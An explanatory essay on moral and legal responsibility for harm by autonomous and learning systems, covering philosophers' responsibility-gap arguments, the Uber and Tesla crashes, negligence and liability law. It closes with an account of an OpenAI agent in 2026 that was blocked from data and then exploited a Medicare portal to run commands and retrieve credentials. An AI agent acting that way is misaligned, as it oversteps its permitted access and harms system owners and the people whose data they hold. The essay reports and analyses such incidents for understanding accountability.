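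Unlike an autonomous weapon, a human soldier can reconsider when a situation looks wrong, and one soldier's mistake doesn't show up in every other soldier at once. Human supervision after launch only partly makes up for this difference, because the overseer may have just seconds to notice and diagnose a mistake. Opponents of a new treaty can still point out that soldiers are unpredictable too, and that the existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons.

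Governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, at a five-day review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. During the meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision.

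The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and repeated its demand for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. For now, no treaty makes predictability a separate test, so commanders must judge under the existing rules whether they know enough about what a weapon will do.

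## Who is responsible for behaviour nobody foresaw

A commander might judge a weapon carefully and still see it cause harm that neither she nor its makers could have predicted. It seems unfair to blame her and pointless to blame the weapon. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no one meets the conditions for blame. They disagree about whether such gaps exist. Courts were deciding how much a person must foresee to be liable long before this debate began, and they often require less foresight than the philosophers do.

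### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), introduced the problem roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns can't always predict or control what it does.
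3. The machine can't answer for its actions itself.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

The maker of an ordinary machine hands control to the operator by telling him how it will behave. A candle needs no written manual because everyone knows what candles do, so a man who burns his house down with one is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. But when a machine's behaviour changes with experience, nobody can tell the operator in advance how it will behave.

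Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually be as short as possible overall, but it can't predict what the lift will do on a particular morning. It can't remove all the errors either, because the lift learns by trial and error.

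Matthias argues that programmers have given up control in stages. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and correct any mistake in it, but one who trains a neural network can only test it, because what it has learned is spread across a huge set of numerical weights. If the network keeps learning in use, the test results become outdated. If it controls an agent that acts far away, the agent may do harm long before the programmer hears about it.

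Current language models only partly fit this description. Developers usually fix a model's weights before release, so the model doesn't keep changing as the lift does. But they still can't predict its future behaviour by inspecting the weights.

Matthias focuses on the people around a machine and says little about whether the machine itself could be held responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it could not.

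### Weapons and the wish to punish

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It hasn't malfunctioned, and it has a military reason, such as avoiding having to guard prisoners. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less its choices reflect the programmers' instructions. The officer who sent it out didn't choose this target. Sparrow argues that the aircraft can't be responsible either, because we would have to be able to punish it, and we can't punish something that can't suffer.

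In "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to bear full responsibility themselves.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher is also concerned with punishment. Lawmakers can make a company compensate victims even if it doesn't deserve blame, but they can't assign punishment the same way if, as retributivists believe, only someone who deserves punishment should receive it. People who have lost a relative to a robot will probably still want to see someone punished. Danaher worries that they will pick a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law, though he mentions that some people would be glad if robots made us care less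 about retribution. People do blame machines in experiments, but blaming a machine doesn't give anyone a way to punish it.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Critics have attacked every step of the argument, starting with how much a person needs to foresee to be responsible. A woman who lets a bad-tempered dog loose in a playground doesn't know which child it will bite, or when. She is still responsible for the bite, because she could foresee that the dog might bite a child.

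The same reasoning applies to the lift. Suppose it answers 200,000 calls a year and strands someone for half an hour once in every 100,000 calls. Its manufacturer can expect two strandings a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻² = 86%. The manufacturer therefore knows that the lift will probably strand somebody that year, even though it knows nothing about the executive or his meeting.

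Matthias dismisses this in a footnote. He argues that even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, that doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help settle who is responsible. This seems too quick, because we hold drivers responsible for going too fast on ice even though nobody can guarantee that a particular driver will or won't skid.

A defender of the gap could better reply that a "kind" of harm can be defined as broadly as one likes. Everyone can foresee that something may go wrong with a machine. If that were enough, manufacturers would be responsible for everything their products did. The description has to be narrow enough that the manufacturer knows what to guard against. Before researchers discovered emergent misalignment, a developer who fine-tuned a model on insecure code could have foreseen that it would write more insecure code, but probably not that it would praise the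 Nazis. Now a developer can foresee both. Such gaps may therefore be real but short-lived, as long as whoever discovers a new kind of failure tells others.

### Responsibility for taking the risk

A second objection is that deploying a system one can't predict may itself be wrong. A person is negligent if she doesn't take reasonable care, and reckless if she knowingly takes a risk she can't justify. Neither requires her to foresee exactly what happens. So a company that defends itself by saying it had no idea what its system would do may be admitting negligence. Matthias partly accepts this, since he says a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of this type without advertising the dangers.

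But some risks are reasonable to take. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which means it raises more false alarms. A false diagnosis harms a healthy patient, yet the designers seem to have done what they should. If people are responsible only for careless deployment, nobody is responsible for that harm.

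It isn't obvious that anyone should be responsible for behaviour nobody foresaw. Matthias also describes a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a delay of 20 minutes, and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. He accepts that nobody is responsible in that case and that society bears the loss. A false alarm from a well-designed program seems similar to that accident, or to a side effect of a properly tested drug. So people who argue that learning machines create a responsibility gap have to explain why they don't treat the harm these machines do as ordinary bad luck.

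Sparrow can answer that a human pilot who bombed surrendering soldiers would be a war criminal, so it would be strange to call the same act by an autonomous aircraft an accident. This answer assumes that the aircraft really chose to bomb them. If the aircraft is just a complicated mechanism, the bombing is an accident or somebody's negligence. If it is an agent like the pilot, perhaps it is responsible itself. Sparrow needs it to be something in between, able to choose but not responsible for its choices. The comparison with child soldiers shows that such an agent is possible, but it doesn't show that any machine is one.

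### Accepting or sharing responsibility

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. If no officer would accept it, the army couldn't use the weapon. The arrangement would give victims someone to hold responsible, and an officer who expected to be punished for the weapon's actions would probably ask hard questions about how it was tested.

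However, agreeing to take the consequences doesn't make someone guilty. If a man agrees to take the penalty points for his wife's speeding, she is still the one who was speeding. Punishing the officer might satisfy someone who thinks punishment is mainly for deterrence, but a retributivist would say the officer had volunteered to be a scapegoat. Junior staff might also find it hard to refuse.

Another proposal is to consider everyone involved together. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that present-day machines mostly act together with people, who set the machines' goals, supervise them and can update or stop them. On this view, it is a mistake to ask only whether the machine or the person closest to it controlled the outcome.

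Hundreds of people may each have made a small and reasonable contribution to a harmful result. Political philosophers called this the problem of many hands long before anyone worried about learning machines. One response is to hold the company responsible as a whole, since it can know things that no single employee knows and can change its procedures. This probably helps more with compensation and reform than with Danaher's wish to see a guilty person punished.

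### Whether gaps are new, or bad

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a special gap in responsibility. He argues that people hold one another responsible in several ways, and that some of these can extend to machines. For example, we might judge that a machine's conduct reflects badly on it, or demand that it change. Someone who believes the gap exists can reply that changing a machine is just repairing it, and that a grieving family wants more than a repair.

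Peter Königs (2022) challenges those who argue that responsibility gaps exist to say exactly when they occur and why they would matter. He considers whether gaps would have bad consequences or violate the rules of just war, and finds neither worry convincing. To illustrate his doubts, suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, 60 of them through somebody's fault. Driverless cars replace them and kill 10 a year, and nobody is at fault for any of those deaths. The number of deaths for which it seems someone should be to blame, but nobody is, may have risen from zero to ten. But total deaths have fallen by 90, and most people would surely prefer that.

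The ten families might agree and still want an explanation. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) think the debate has been too narrow for this reason, and distinguish four gaps. The examples here imagine a hospital that uses a diagnostic program:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The program gives a false diagnosis, and nobody was careless |
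| Moral accountability | Someone involved who can explain what she did and why | The doctor can't tell the patient why she accepted the diagnosis |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain and justify the decision to citizens | The health minister can't say how the program works or who checked it |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm | The designers assume that the hospital will catch errors, and the hospital assumes the opposite |

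Matthias and Danaher are mostly concerned with culpability. The other gaps can arise even with a program that never learns, and people can address them in advance, for instance by keeping better records or deciding who must check what. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore reject both the view that the problem is hopeless and the view that it is imaginary. They also doubt that a new law or a technical fix would solve all of it. For example, a fund that paid every victim promptly would not help the doctor explain the diagnosis.

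### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, even if they had very little control. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

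One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, which made the accident much worse. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water there was. The operators had to judge this from a different tank, and they misjudged it because that tank stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started the accident, and had decided not to shut the reactor down. Elish objects to accounts of the accident that look only at the operators' mistakes, though she doesn't deny that they made them.

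Calling someone a moral crumple zone implies that she had little control and that she got more than her share of the blame. Two fatal car crashes show that one can be true without the other.

### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her and each time ignored her earlier positions. Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. They had also delayed hard braking by a second to avoid false alarms, and had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. This left the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, as the last protection.

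Uber's safety driver had a brake pedal and a clear duty to watch the road. The investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. She therefore had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who were trying to understand the situation with misleading instruments. But Uber had given her a monitoring task that people are known to do badly over long periods. It had also recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked whether its drivers were paying attention. The investigators gave her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

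In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family. Elish wrote when charges against Vasquez were still only a possibility. The outcome supports Elish's claim about blame better than her claim about control. Vasquez deserved some blame, but Uber had made one person's attention its main safeguard and was not punished.

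People often cross roads in the wrong place, and any engineer could have foreseen that someone would, so this case isn't a good example of a responsibility gap either.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. He dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car went straight through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

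In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the harm at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

Tesla maintained that McGee alone was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. After the fatal Autopilot crash of May 2016, federal investigators had already recommended that Tesla and other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla could foresee that drivers would look away in places where Autopilot couldn't drive safely, even if it couldn't have foreseen that McGee would drop his phone.

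Awad and colleagues feared that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers when the driver had also made a mistake. This jury assigned the driver twice as much responsibility as Tesla, but still held the company partly responsible. One verdict is weak evidence of how juries behave in general, and a verdict can change on appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn it, which left Tesla to appeal to a higher court.

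The punitive damages are also relevant to Danaher's argument. If a jury can punish a company for its own decisions about a machine, the company may be a reasonable target after all for some of the retribution people want.

### What negligence law requires people to foresee

In negligence cases, common-law courts ask whether the defendant should have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Two British cases show how much the outcome depends on how the court describes the kind of harm.

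In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went to explore. A lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords held that burns were a foreseeable result of leaving paraffin lamps where children could reach them, so the boy won.

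In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a lid into a bath of extremely hot liquid. Nobody knew that the lid would react chemically at that temperature. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The employer could have foreseen burns from a splash, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, so the injured man lost his case.

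A lawyer could describe an AI agent's misbehaviour broadly or narrowly. Most developers could foresee that an agent might get information by a route it shouldn't use, because researchers have been collecting examples of AI systems reaching their goals by unintended routes since at least 2018. But if the lawyer describes the harm as an agent exploiting a particular flaw in a government server, perhaps nobody could have foreseen it.

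A defendant who could foresee the harm still isn't negligent if she took reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is required if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. Suppose that isolating a test from the internet would cost a developer $50,000, and that an agent which escaped would do $10 million of damage. If a careful developer would put the chance of this at 1%, then P × L is $100,000 and it is negligent not to isolate the test. If she would put it at 0.1%, P × L is only $10,000, and leaving the precaution out isn't negligent. What matters is the estimate that a reasonable developer would have made at the time, so every published incident makes it harder for the next defendant to argue that the risk seemed small.

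### Liability without negligence

A victim may not be able to find out enough about a company's engineering to prove negligence. Courts and lawmakers have responded with strict product liability, under which even a careful manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product. In a leading American case, *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and hit a man on the forehead. The California Supreme Court held that he didn't have to prove negligence by the manufacturer.

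He did have to show that the tool was defective. Many American courts call a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A product can hurt someone without being defective, as a sharp kitchen knife can.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to bring claims against the makers of AI systems. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under a 1985 directive. The new directive counts software as a product, and courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared later if the defect came from an update within the manufacturer's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

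The directive also helps claimants prove their case when the company knows more about the product than they do. If a company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court will presume that the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect is likely.

Matthias's lift manufacturer could therefore no longer avoid liability just by saying that the lift had changed itself. The executive still couldn't claim for his missed meeting, because the directive covers death, injury and certain damage to property and data, but not lost business on its own. The manufacturer would also have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge hadn't allowed anyone to discover the defect. Proving this is much harder than proving that the company itself didn't know about the defect, and member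 states can restrict the defence. If the defence succeeds, the victim may get nothing. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on negligence claims involving AI, but dropped it in 2025.

California's narrower measure, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In effect, a defendant can't rely on Matthias's conclusion in court, but she can still use much of his argument. The law allows other defences, including evidence that she didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or shares the fault with someone else. A claimant still has to prove negligence or a defect.

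Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility in advance. Before a car can legally drive itself, a company must become its "authorised self-driving entity" and answer to regulators for how it drives. A person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, though she must take over when the car issues a valid request. Regulators can fine the company, and managers who hide safety information can face criminal charges. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays victims first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

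This is close to what Champagne and Tonkens proposed for weapons, but with a company in place of an officer. It also partly removes the moral crumple zone. It wouldn't have helped Vasquez or McGee, because the immunity applies only in cars that the government has authorised to drive themselves, and both were supposed to be supervising. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

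### The Medicare portal

None of these laws fits an AI agent that enters a computer system without hurting anyone. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, for example, an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model was for internal use only and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

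Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found that it could make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without a password. It ran commands, read internal files and wrote a file of its own. OpenAI and the government both said they had found no sign that it had reached anyone's medical records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent had decided to "scale the fence" after the portal blocked its access to some information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

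OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review that followed its agents' attack on the technology company Hugging Face. OpenAI told the Australians on 10 September by emailing an address for tips from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI wrote in the email that there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its later statement, as IT-Online reports it, lists credentials among what the model retrieved.

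OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for both the unauthorised access and the company's response. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to answer questions from a parliamentary committee. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* notes that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Kwon apologised again and said that the company should have told the Australians much sooner. He also agreed that they might never have discovered the breach themselves, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

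Much of the criticism was about the delay. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way. Assessing that complaint doesn't require a theory of machine agency, because people at OpenAI knew about the breach for about a month and chose when and how to report it. Responsibility for the breach itself is harder to assign, because nobody seems to have known about it at the time. The government didn't put all the blame on OpenAI. Albanese said that the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

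Nobody has faced criminal charges. The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime, had not begun an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The lack of charges therefore doesn't show how a court would have ruled, but a prosecutor would probably have had trouble. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires someone to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. The agent's behaviour might look intentional and knowing, but the law applies to people and companies, and OpenAI's staff apparently learned what the agent had done only in August. A court can sometimes attribute a guilty state of mind to a company whose culture tolerated the offence, but nobody has tested this in a case involving an AI agent.

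The culpability gap, one of the four that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, is therefore still open in this case, at least in criminal law. The hearing, the published account and the emails that the government released to parliament have provided some public accountability, although the government has kept its full review secret. OpenAI's promises to notify victims immediately and to monitor its models more closely in training concern active responsibility.

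In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from the review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. One recommendation asks agencies to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if an AI model it developed did something harmful and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would have to show which steps were reasonable, which depends on what a careful developer could have foreseen, but they wouldn't have to find an employee who knew what the model was doing. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". A developer would already find that hard to argue, because by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.
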